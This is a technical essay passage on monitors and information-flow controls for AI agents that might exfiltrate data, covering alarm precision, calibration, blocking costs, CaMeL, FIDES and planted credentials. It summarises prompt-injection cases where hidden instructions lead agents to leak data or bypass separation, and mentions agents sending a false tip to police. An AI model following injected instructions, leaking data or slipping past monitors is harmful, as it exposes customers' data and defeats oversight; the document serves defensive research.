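Alarm precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates and on the base rate, which is how common real exfiltration attempts are among everything the monitor checks. As a share of all actions, correct alarms equal the detection rate times the base rate, and false alarms equal the false-alarm rate times the share of actions that are harmless. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the precision:

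precision = (detection rate × base rate) / [detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

An operator needs to know how often an alarm comes from an exfiltration attempt. Testers measure how often an attempt sets off an alarm, and Bayes' rule converts that into the figure the operator needs.

Suppose a monitor has a 99% detection rate and the same 1.5% false-alarm rate as Chauhan and Revankar's credential probe. The table shows what happens when the monitor checks a million actions.

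| | One attempt in 10,000 actions | One attempt in 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Real attempts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | About 15,000 | 14,850 |
| Alarm precision | 0.66% | 40% |

At a base rate of one attempt in 10,000, an operator would have to review about 150 alarms to find each real attempt. If the rate were one in 100, four in ten of the same monitor's alarms would be right. Both rates are assumptions, and real ones probably differ a lot between, for example, a coding agent on an isolated machine and an office agent that reads email from strangers.

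An operator who doesn't know the base rate can still work out how much an alarm raises the odds of a real attempt. An alarm is 66 times as likely on a real attempt as on a harmless action (0.99 / 0.015), so it multiplies the odds by 66. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 66 to 9,999, which is the 0.66% probability in the table. For alarms to be right at least half the time, at least one action in 67 would have to be a real attempt.

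Improving the detection rate would barely raise precision. A monitor that caught all 100 attempts would still have a precision of only 0.66%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would roughly double it. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring, since only one of about 985,000 unflagged actions is an attempt, but that is mostly because attempts are rare to begin with.

A vague sentence is probably much weaker evidence than an alarm from this monitor. Suppose a sentence like "maybe an online formatter could take the file?" appears in 80% of the runs that end in an improper upload and in 10% of the runs that don't. These figures are invented, but the second has to include careful agents that consider an online formatter and then use a local script. Finding the sentence would multiply the odds of an improper upload by only 8. If one run in 100 ends in an improper upload, a run containing the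 sentence has about a 7% chance of ending in one.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring the base rate when judging such probabilities. A longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

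Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, one record in 50,000 would be part of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With the same false-alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that the ability to avoid false alarms limits such a detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

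Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. In Axelsson's scenario, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been right. A few other detectors came close to the required rate.

People also stop responding to a system that is usually wrong. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson drew on research into the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. Even the monitor with 40% precision would be past that point, because 60% of its alarms would be false.

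Axelsson's base rates were also assumptions, and the article calls them subjective. It also says that proving detectors can't meet the standard would take as much work as proving they can. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### Measurements on AI agents

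The problem is easy to miss in tests of agent monitors because so many of the test cases are attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' tool calls. In test sets that mixed harmless and bad cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples.

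They then calculated how several detectors would perform if attacks were rarer. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. At a 0.1% attack rate, its precision would be 0.4%. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's request, on recorded AgentDojo runs. Based on those results, its precision would be 9.6% at a 2% attack rate.

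Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector with 7.6% precision would have 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often send files to outside suppliers might therefore get far more false alarms than a published test suggests.

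Some researchers now design their tests to account for this. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, leave out measures that depend on how common misuse is in the test. They instead report how much misuse a monitor detects with false alarms held below 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before they happen, calculates precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. The researchers took this figure from an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, as the nearest available substitute. They count a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. If one case in 10,000 were bad, a monitor that only just met both conditions would be right in about 0.27% of its alarms.

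In Anthropic's test of its auto-mode classifier, the harmless actions were real tool calls by the company's employees. With its 0.4% false-alarm rate and 5.7% miss rate, the full system would have a precision of 2.3% with one attempt in 10,000 and 70% with one in 100. This is clearly better than the 1.5% monitor, although the calculation mixes real harmless work with artificial attempts. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto. It presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

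OpenAI's internal monitoring shows that the false-alarm rate can be well below 1.5%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, there was at most about one false alarm in 10,000 trajectories. A monitor that raises so few alarms may miss real incidents. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, but employees may not have noticed every incident.

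### False alarms over a long task

False alarms build up over the steps of a task as they do over the passages of a transcript. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless task is:

1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per step)^(number of steps)

| Steps in a harmless task | 1.5% per step | 0.4% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 14% | 4% |
| 50 | 53% | 18% |
| 200 | 95% | 55% |

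If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1.5% of steps, an alarm somewhere in a 200-step task is almost no evidence that the task contains an attempt. A million actions make 5,000 such tasks. With one attempt in 10,000 actions, at most 100 of those tasks, or 2%, contain an attempt. The monitor raises an alarm in nearly all of those 100, but also in about 4,660 of the 4,900 harmless ones. A task with at least one alarm therefore has a 2.1% chance of containing an attempt, compared with 2% for a task picked at random. To keep false alarms to 5% of harmless 200-step tasks, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 3,900 steps.

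Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a harmless task involving account numbers and outside websites may look suspicious throughout. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false-alarm rate per step therefore doesn't determine the rate per task. If all the false alarms fell in the same few tasks, as few as 1.5% of harmless tasks might trigger one.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how much this clustering helps. In the experiment, one agent held a secret, such as an access token, and another pressed it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. A probe read the first agent's activations before each output. Its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of calls in control runs, where nobody asked for the secret. In runs where the agent kept the secret, the probe scored a median of 23 calls, so independent errors at that rate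 would have caused at least one false alarm in about 69% of these runs. The actual figure was 59%, so clustering helped, but stopping the agent at every alarm would still have halted most of the runs in which it kept the secret.

The same probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, and 24% of its alarms were right. About 2% of the calls in this test were leaks, because the other agent kept asking for the secret. Leaks would probably be rarer in ordinary work, which would make precision much lower. A stricter threshold flagged only about one in twenty of the runs where the agent did not leak, but it caught the first leak in 26% of the runs that had one.

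### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance

A monitor's scores are calibrated if they match how often actions are real exfiltration attempts, so that 90% of the actions scoring 0.9 are attempts. Scores calibrated at one base rate are wrong at another. Researchers often train a probe on equal numbers of attempts and harmless cases, which makes the starting odds even. If the probe's scores are calibrated for that mixture, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so it multiplies the starting odds by 9. Where one action in 100 is an attempt, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. Where one in 10,000 is an attempt, the chance is about 0.09%.

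An operator who knew the base rate could correct the scores this way, provided the bad and harmless cases were otherwise like the ones in training. To check the corrected scores, the operator would group actions by score and count how many in each group were real attempts. That takes a lot of labelled data when attempts are rare. If one action in 10,000 were an attempt, someone would have to label about 100,000 actions to find ten attempts, and those ten would be spread over all the groups.

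### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration avoids this problem by setting a threshold without treating the scores as probabilities. Suppose a company runs its monitor on 99 harmless tasks, records the highest score in each, and then raises an alarm only when a new task scores above the fifth-highest of these. If the new task is harmless and comes from the same kind of work, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five and raises a false alarm is therefore 5%, or slightly less if some scores are tied.

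*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to monitors that check a model's output as it appears. The limit applies to the whole sequence, so it already accounts for false alarms adding up over many steps. The basic guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the company might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a rate above the limit. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but it usually requires more data and a more cautious threshold.

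Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. With fewer, all of them could too easily score below the threshold by luck, even if the true rate were above 5%. One of Gao's own tests had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, so the method set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. By the same formula, certifying a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless cases. If one case in 10,000 were an exfiltration attempt, the 1.5% monitor would need roughly that false-alarm rate for half of its alarms to be right.

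Neither version guarantees that the monitor detects anything. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. The method also doesn't guarantee any level of precision, because it doesn't use the base rate.

The false-alarm guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration tasks and the new ones are similar enough to swap places without changing the statistics. A company that calibrated its monitor on complaint summaries would lose the guarantee if it gave the agent invoices to process, or perhaps if it just added a new tool. Changes of this kind can make a large difference:

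- On unfamiliar AgentDojo tasks, the thresholds that Gao had set for at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%.
- Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the tools from a detector, as if every tool were new. Its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%.
- Raghav tried setting a threshold on the runs used to train the probe, aiming for alarms in about one in twenty of the runs where the agent held out. On new runs, it was 29%.

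Raghav's threshold was not a conformal one, but the result shows why calibration needs data that the monitor has not already learned from.

A new kind of attack can make the detection rate fall sharply while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, because the harmless tasks haven't changed. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might not notice.

### Adding a second monitor

Requiring two monitors to agree can remove many false alarms. Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. Both would flag 98 of the 100 real attempts in the million actions (0.99 × 0.99), but only about 225 harmless actions (0.015 × 0.015 × 999,900), compared with 15,000 for one monitor alone. Precision would rise from 0.66% to about 30%.

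By the same arithmetic, a third monitor would raise precision to about 97%, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent. Two monitors that both react to account numbers near a web address will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor flags half of the harmless actions that the first has flagged, about 7,500 false alarms remain, and precision is only 1.3%.

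Two monitors are especially likely to make the same mistakes if both learned from attacked and clean runs. Sinha's first probe, for example, flagged every attacked agent that stayed safe. Another good detector of injected instructions would probably flag the same agents, so requiring both to agree would remove few or none of those false alarms.

Raghav paired the probe with monitors that read the same conversation as text, and required both to agree before raising an alarm. With false alarms limited to one in twenty of the runs without a leak, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. The text monitors missed most leaks at that limit, so requiring agreement discarded leaks that the probe had found. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted message.

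A second check can sometimes correct false alarms without any new information. Both stages of Anthropic's classifier receive the same input, yet the second stage removes most of the first stage's false alarms. The first stage answers quickly and is designed to favour blocking, so it makes many mistakes that slower reasoning can correct. Raghav's text monitors had no such advantage over the probe.

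Raising an alarm when either monitor fires catches more attempts, but with two independent monitors the false-alarm rate would nearly double to 3%, and precision would fall to 0.33%. Chauhan and Revankar combined the alarms in their prototype this way, which is why its false-alarm rate was slightly higher than that of the probe alone.

An operator can also raise the base rate by having the monitor check fewer actions. Suppose one action in 100 sends data outside the company, and all the real attempts are among these. If the monitor checks only outbound actions, the base rate rises from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, and the same monitor's precision rises from 0.66% to 40%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because harmless outbound actions look more like leaks than other work does. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues examined most closely flagged 39% of hard negatives, compared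 with 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. Checking only outbound actions also delays detection until the agent proposes one, when its intent is no longer vague.

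## What can justify blocking an action

An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a block if a leak would do enough damage. To decide, the operator can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the flagged action is a leak, C the cost of blocking a harmless action, and H the harm from a leak that goes through. A block costs C only if the action was harmless, and letting the action run costs H only if it was a leak:

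expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of allowing = p × H

Blocking is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives a rule:

block when p > C / (C + H)

If the operator knows nothing about an action except that it set off the alarm, p is the alarm precision. The monitor with a 1.5% false-alarm rate had a precision of 0.66% when one action in 10,000 was a real attempt. If a leak does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block, the rule requires p to be above 1/101, or 0.99%, so this alarm does not justify a block. If a leak does 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the alarm justifies a block.

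In a million actions, blocking on every alarm stops 99 leaks and about 15,000 harmless actions. If preventing one leak is worth 100 wrong blocks, preventing 99 is worth 9,900, fewer than the roughly 15,000 this policy causes. At 1,000 wrong blocks per leak, it is worth 99,000, so the benefit outweighs the harm. The break-even point is about 151 wrong blocks per leak prevented.

### The case for blocking on suspicion

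When a job handles personal data, a leak can cost 1,000 times as much as a wrong block. Suppose that wrongly blocking the customer-records job costs $100 in lost work, and that a leak costs $50 per customer for notices, new account numbers and compensation. With 2,000 customers, the leak costs $100,000. The company also can't recall a file once a stranger has copied it, whereas it can rerun a blocked job the next day.

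A monitor with very low precision can make it possible to run an agent that would otherwise be too dangerous. If a leak were 20,000 times as harmful as a wrong block and one action in 10,000 were an attempted leak, an operator without a monitor would have to block every action. With the monitor, an action that raised no alarm would have about a one in 985,000 chance of being a leak, so the operator could allow about 98% of actions and block the rest.

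The UK AI Security Institute supports using monitors to block actions. Taylor and colleagues describe blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight, because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes intervening earlier, when a model's chain of thought expresses a concerning intention.

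The cost rule can also justify stopping a run early. With the invented figures used earlier, a run that contains the sentence about an online formatter has about a 7% chance of ending in an improper upload. Stopping it would be justified if a leak did more than about 12 times as much harm as a mistaken stop. An operator with sensitive data could reasonably conclude that waiting for proof is riskier than stopping the run.

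### If the probability is only a guess

The rule needs a value for p, which depends on a base rate that most operators can only guess. The table shows how much the answer changes with the base rate for the same monitor.

| Real attempts | Alarm precision | Ratio of leak cost to wrong-block cost above which blocking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 actions | 6.2% | About 15 |
| 1 in 10,000 actions | 0.66% | About 151 |
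| 1 in 100,000 actions | 0.066% | About 1,515 |

At a ratio of 10, the operator should allow the action at all three rates. At 1,000, the operator should block it at the first two rates but not at the third, and at 10,000 the operator should block it at all three. A rough guess is therefore enough when one kind of error is much worse than the other.

Uncertainty about the base rate is not alone a reason to let the action run. If the operator thinks base rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely, the chance that an alarm is right is about 3.2%, and blocking is justified if a leak would do more than about 30 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The higher rate mostly determines this average because it accounts for nearly all the leaks.

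It is also uncertain how much harm a false alarm does and how much a block prevents. This monitor would raise an average of three false alarms in a harmless 200-step task. The first might delay the work by a few minutes, but after a hundred, employees might switch the monitor off or move the work to a tool without one. A block also prevents less harm if the agent then finds another unsafe route. If that happened half the time, the break-even ratio at one attempt in 10,000 would double to about 300.

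### If there is no action to refuse

When an agent has only considered using a formatter, the operator can end the job now or let it continue and check any upload. Ending the job helps only with leaks that the check would miss. If the check catches 90% of improper uploads, the break-even ratio for ending the job rises from about 12 to about 124. If it catches 99%, the ratio rises to about 1,240, which is above the example's ratio of 1,000, so letting the job continue is the better choice. Ending a whole job is also usually more disruptive than refusing one upload.

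This reply depends on a good check at the point of upload. In AISI's sandbox tests, a monitor that read only actions missed many escapes, so an operator can't assume such a check will be reliable. An agent with a command line also has many ways to send a file, and a check on the upload tool covers only one of them. Without a reliable later check, an operator has a good reason to act on the agent's thought. Even then, cutting off the agent's access to outside services may be less disruptive than ending the job.

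### When a hold costs less than a block

Once there is a specific upload, the operator can also pause it for review. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists human review alongside automated safeguards as a response that monitoring can trigger, and warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Let D be the cost of the review, including the delay, r the share of leaks that the reviewer refuses, and w the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses:

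expected cost of holding = D + (1 − p) × w × C + p × (1 − r) × H

The next table gives the expected cost of each response to one alarm at 0.66% precision. A wrong block costs $100, an ordinary review costs $5, and reviewers wrongly refuse 2% of harmless actions. A careful reviewer catches 90% of leaks.

| Response | If a leak costs $10,000 | If a leak costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | $66 | $656 |
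| Block | $99 | $99 |
| Hold, careful reviewer | $14 | $73 |
| Hold, reviewer who misses half the leaks | $40 | $335 |
| Hold, careful reviewer, but the delay raises the review cost to $95 | $104 | $163 |

A quick, careful review is the cheapest response in both columns. If a leak would cost $10,000, holding the action for review is better than blocking it, even if the reviewer misses half the leaks. If a leak would cost $100,000, review is better only if the reviewer catches at least 86% of leaks, and at $1 million the reviewer must catch nearly 99%. A slow review can cost more than a block because every harmless action has to wait for it.

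Few reviewers are likely to stay that accurate when they see about 150 harmless actions for every leak. Anthropic saw approval fatigue among Claude Code's users. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that relying on approval requests also exposes people to attackers who talk them into approving an action.

The reviewer also needs a list of the company's suppliers, because the agent's reasoning alone gives them little more information than the monitor had.

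### Evidence from behaviour

Some responses go far beyond refusing one upload, such as a company withdrawing an agent from every department or a developer no longer offering a model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from inside a model is unlikely to persuade enough people to take strong and costly action like this unless they can also see that the model did something wrong.

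Redwood Research gives the example of a tool trained to report honestly what a model knows. The tool reports that an action would have very bad consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this report would prompt a strong response, even if the tool had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It also doubts that a strong response would follow if a deception probe fired more often when researchers offered the model a fake chance to escape.

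The exception is internal evidence that behaviour substantially supports. Internal reasoning that looks malign could be convincing if the malign parts also predict what the model does. Sinha's retrained probe partly meets this standard because it predicted unsafe tool calls on familiar tasks, but it did much worse on new attack wordings. Similarly, a certain kind of sentence would be stronger evidence if records showed that agents usually upload files after writing it.

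The argument is about what will persuade people, and it still allows less demanding uses of internal signals. Researchers can use them to find inputs on which a model visibly misbehaves, although Redwood Research cautions that a hard enough search might make any model look misaligned. Staff who trust a signal can tighten their own precautions. A company could also commit in advance to a particular response to an alarm, so that it would not have to persuade everyone afterward. Holding one upload because of a probe's score is consistent with the argument, but telling the whole company that the agent is malicious would require evidence of what the agent did.

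Records of an agent's reasoning are also useful after an incident. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that capabilities must not advance at the expense of our ability to scrutinise these systems. In one incident they cite, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. If the customer file leaked, the upload log would show where it went, and the reasoning might show why. The company therefore has reason to keep these records even when an alarm doesn't justify a block.

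### What an enforcement rule checks

An enforcement rule is a fixed check that gives the same answer whenever the observable facts are the same. For a data transfer, the useful facts are the recipient, the data's label, the permissions of the person the agent is working for, and the purpose of the transfer.

| Fact | What the rule compares | In the customer-records job |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The address in the tool call with an approved list | The formatting service is not on the list |
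| Data label | The file's label with what the recipient may receive | The file is marked as customers' personal data |
| Permission | The requested action with what the user may do | The employee may read the file but not send it outside the company |
| Purpose | The purpose recorded for the job with the purpose the company has approved | A contract might cover formatting tables but not marketing |

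To make these comparisons, a rule has to check the call's arguments, including the address and the file. Sinha's rule checked only the tool's name.

Purpose is the hardest fact to check because a tool call doesn't contain it. An agent could label any upload "for formatting", so the company has to record the purpose before the job starts, where the agent can't change it.

A failed check changes the calculation of whether to block an action. If company policy forbids sending customers' data to unlisted services, an upload to one is unauthorised whatever the agent intended. The probability of a violation is then close to 1, and the main remaining doubt is whether the list and labels are up to date. As a rule of thumb, Microsoft advises agent designers to assume that a model's mistake or an injected prompt can cause anything that a user's prompt can.

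### CaMeL

A rule about data needs to know where the data came from, and an agent can lose track of this when it summarises a file or copies part of it into an email. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps that information attached. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. For the customer-records job, the steps would be:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the complaints, and writes a short program. The program opens the file, has another model summarise the complaints, and emails the table to the manager.
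2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs someone to read the complaints, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case the table.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

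An instruction hidden in a complaint can affect the table, for example by making the quarantined model omit something, but it can't add a step to the program. If the program takes an email address from a complaint, an attacker could still supply that address, and the policy has to block its use. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that forbids sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

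Separating the two models protects against attackers, but not against unsafe steps that the planning model itself includes in the program. If its initial program uploaded data to an online formatter to make a neater table, only the policy would stop the upload.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new runs of CaMeL that show how much depends on its policy checks. With the checks off, some injections succeeded. In two of these cases, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with an instruction for each tool, which let an attacker bypass the separation. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed policies of this kind reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo.

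CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a program might spend an hour analysing complaints before the policy refuses the upload at the end. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs. Their system maps the program's possible paths and looks for any that break a rule, such as by sending a message to an address from an untrusted source. It returns the offending path so the planning model can repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. By examining a definite plan, it gives an operator the early notice that a monitor of vague thoughts is meant to provide.

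CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator then put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email address to its program.

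These agents ran without data policies. A recipient policy might have failed too, because the messaging agent copied the applicants' details from a trusted request and had no tag showing where the details came from.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore seldom exploited the gap between agents, although the hand-built attack shows that an attacker could. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest with the strongest models.

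### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) is more flexible than CaMeL because it lets the planning model read untrusted data, though doing so restricts what the model can do afterwards.

FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if the support team, the manager and the quality team may read the complaints, and the support team, the manager and the finance team may read the account details, then only the support team and the manager may read a table built from both.

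When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker very little influence over the planning model, so a policy can allow the planning model to act after reading it. If the planning model reads the full text, FIDES treats everything it does next as untrusted.

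FIDES then checks each important tool call against one or both of these conditions:

- **Trusted action:** no untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call or the arguments that the policy protects.
- **Permitted readers:** everyone who would receive the data may read it.

Kolluri and colleagues allow data to leave if either condition holds, because they assume that a decision made from trusted information alone is intentional. If an agent thought of the formatter by itself while the complaints stayed hidden in variables, its decision would pass the trusted-action test and the upload would go ahead. A company worried about such shortcuts has to require the permitted-readers condition every time.

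Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They judged that 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against FIDES with checks. The researchers marked every field used by the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so FIDES had very good labels. A company using FIDES would have to work out for itself which fields attackers might write to.

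The checks were expensive. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Application | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES usually completed more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks, but far fewer than an agent with no checks. Many banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Others failed because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the drop in completed tasks is probably smaller with today's models.

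Even with correct labels, FIDES can miss some leaks because it doesn't track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions or from signals such as timing. For example, if the agent emailed an approved address only when a customer was in debt, anyone who saw the email go out would learn about the debt. FIDES also can't stop an injected instruction from making the quarantined model return an empty summary.

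Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approvals by telling the planning model about the policies and letting it ask a person either to approve a single tool call or to declare a piece of data trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, the person can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten calls. In the best case on AgentDojo, the agent needed about half as many approvals as FIDES. The researchers assumed that a person would approve each request, so they did not measure how accurate or fast reviewers are. If a person wrongly declares an email trustworthy, the agent could act on any instruction hidden in it without asking again.

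FIDES is now available outside research. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in the company's Agent Framework in May.

### Planted credentials

An operator can plant a fake password or key, called a honeytoken, in the text the agent reads. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, this doesn't require labels on the data. No legitimate task needs the honeytoken, so if it appears in the agent's output, something has probably gone wrong. The operator can verify that the string appeared without interpreting the agent's thoughts.

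Chauhan and Revankar keep the real credentials in a separate store that only the tools use, so the fakes don't interfere with legitimate work. They generate each fake from the patterns of characters in real credentials of the same type, because an attacker could ignore fakes that looked different. If an attacker can see m real credentials and k fakes, can't tell them apart and takes one at random, the chance of detection is:

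chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the share of leaked fakes that the detector misses. With two real credentials, eight fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detecting an attacker who takes one credential at random is 8/10 × 0.99, or about 79%. Ten more fakes would raise it to 89%. If anything in the text reveals which credentials are real, the attacker can avoid the fakes and the chance falls to zero. If the attacker copies everything, the detector misses the leak only if it misses every fake in the output.

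In a small test, the detector caught 99% of single leaked fakes. On the public benchmark attacks it caught only 30%, compared with 88% for the activation probe, but the detector's false-alarm rate on 1,000 harmless prompts rounded to zero. A test of that size can't rule out an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, if one action in 10,000 were an exfiltration attempt, only about 1% of alarms would be real. The main reason to trust such an alarm is therefore that, by design, no honest output should contain the fake.

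Chauhan and Revankar also recommend searching the arguments of each tool call before it runs, which their prototype doesn't do. The company could add an invented customer with a unique account number to the file and search every outgoing call for that number. This would detect a copy of the whole file, unless the agent had encoded it or removed the account numbers first. It would also raise an alarm on an upload to a formatting service under contract, because finding the number shows that the data is leaving but not whether the recipient is allowed to have it.

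### Deciding the customer-records upload

The approaches give different answers depending on why the agent chose the formatter and whether the company has a contract with it. The table assumes that the complaints stay hidden from the planning model in CaMeL and FIDES, and that the agent doesn't disguise the file.

| Approach | The agent's own idea, no contract | A hidden instruction, no contract | The agent's own idea, with a contract |
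|---|---|---|---|
| Block on every alarm | Blocks if the monitor fires | Blocks if the monitor fires | Wrongly blocks if the monitor fires |
| Hold for a reviewer with the supplier list | Refuses, if the reviewer is careful | Refuses, if the reviewer is careful | Allows after a delay |
| CaMeL without policies | Allows | The upload never enters the program | Allows |
| FIDES, trusted action only | Allows | Blocks, if the planning model read the complaint | Allows |
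| CaMeL or FIDES with a permitted-readers rule | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Planted customer record | Raises an alarm | Raises an alarm | Raises a false alarm |

Only the permitted-readers rule gets all three cases right without relying on a reviewer. It can do this because someone recorded who may read the file and added the formatter when the company signed the contract. If that record is out of date, the rule will make the same mistake every time.

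With that rule in place, the company should let the job continue if the agent only wonders about a formatter, and block the upload if the agent attempts one without a contract. If the company has no such record and the agent attempts an upload, a hold is best if someone can quickly find out who runs the formatter. If nobody can, and a leak would cost $100,000, blocking the upload is the better choice under the cost rule, even if the alarm is probably false.

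## Using uncertain alarms for early warning and guidance

An alarm that is too weak to justify a block can still justify something cheaper. If a response prevents a share e of leaks, it is worth using when:

p × e × H > cost of the response

With the invented figures used earlier, a run that contains the sentence about an online formatter has about a 7% chance of ending in an improper upload. If a leak costs $100,000, the expected loss is about $7,000 per run. A reminder that prevented only one in ten of those uploads would save about $700 per run on average and delay the agent by a few seconds. Even after an alarm with 0.66% precision, the same reminder would save about $66.

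### Six responses in order of cost

| Response | What should trigger it | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fuller log | Any alarm, or the agent opening a file of personal data | The end of the job |
| Run a stronger monitor | A score above a low threshold on a cheap monitor | A clear result on the passage and the next few steps |
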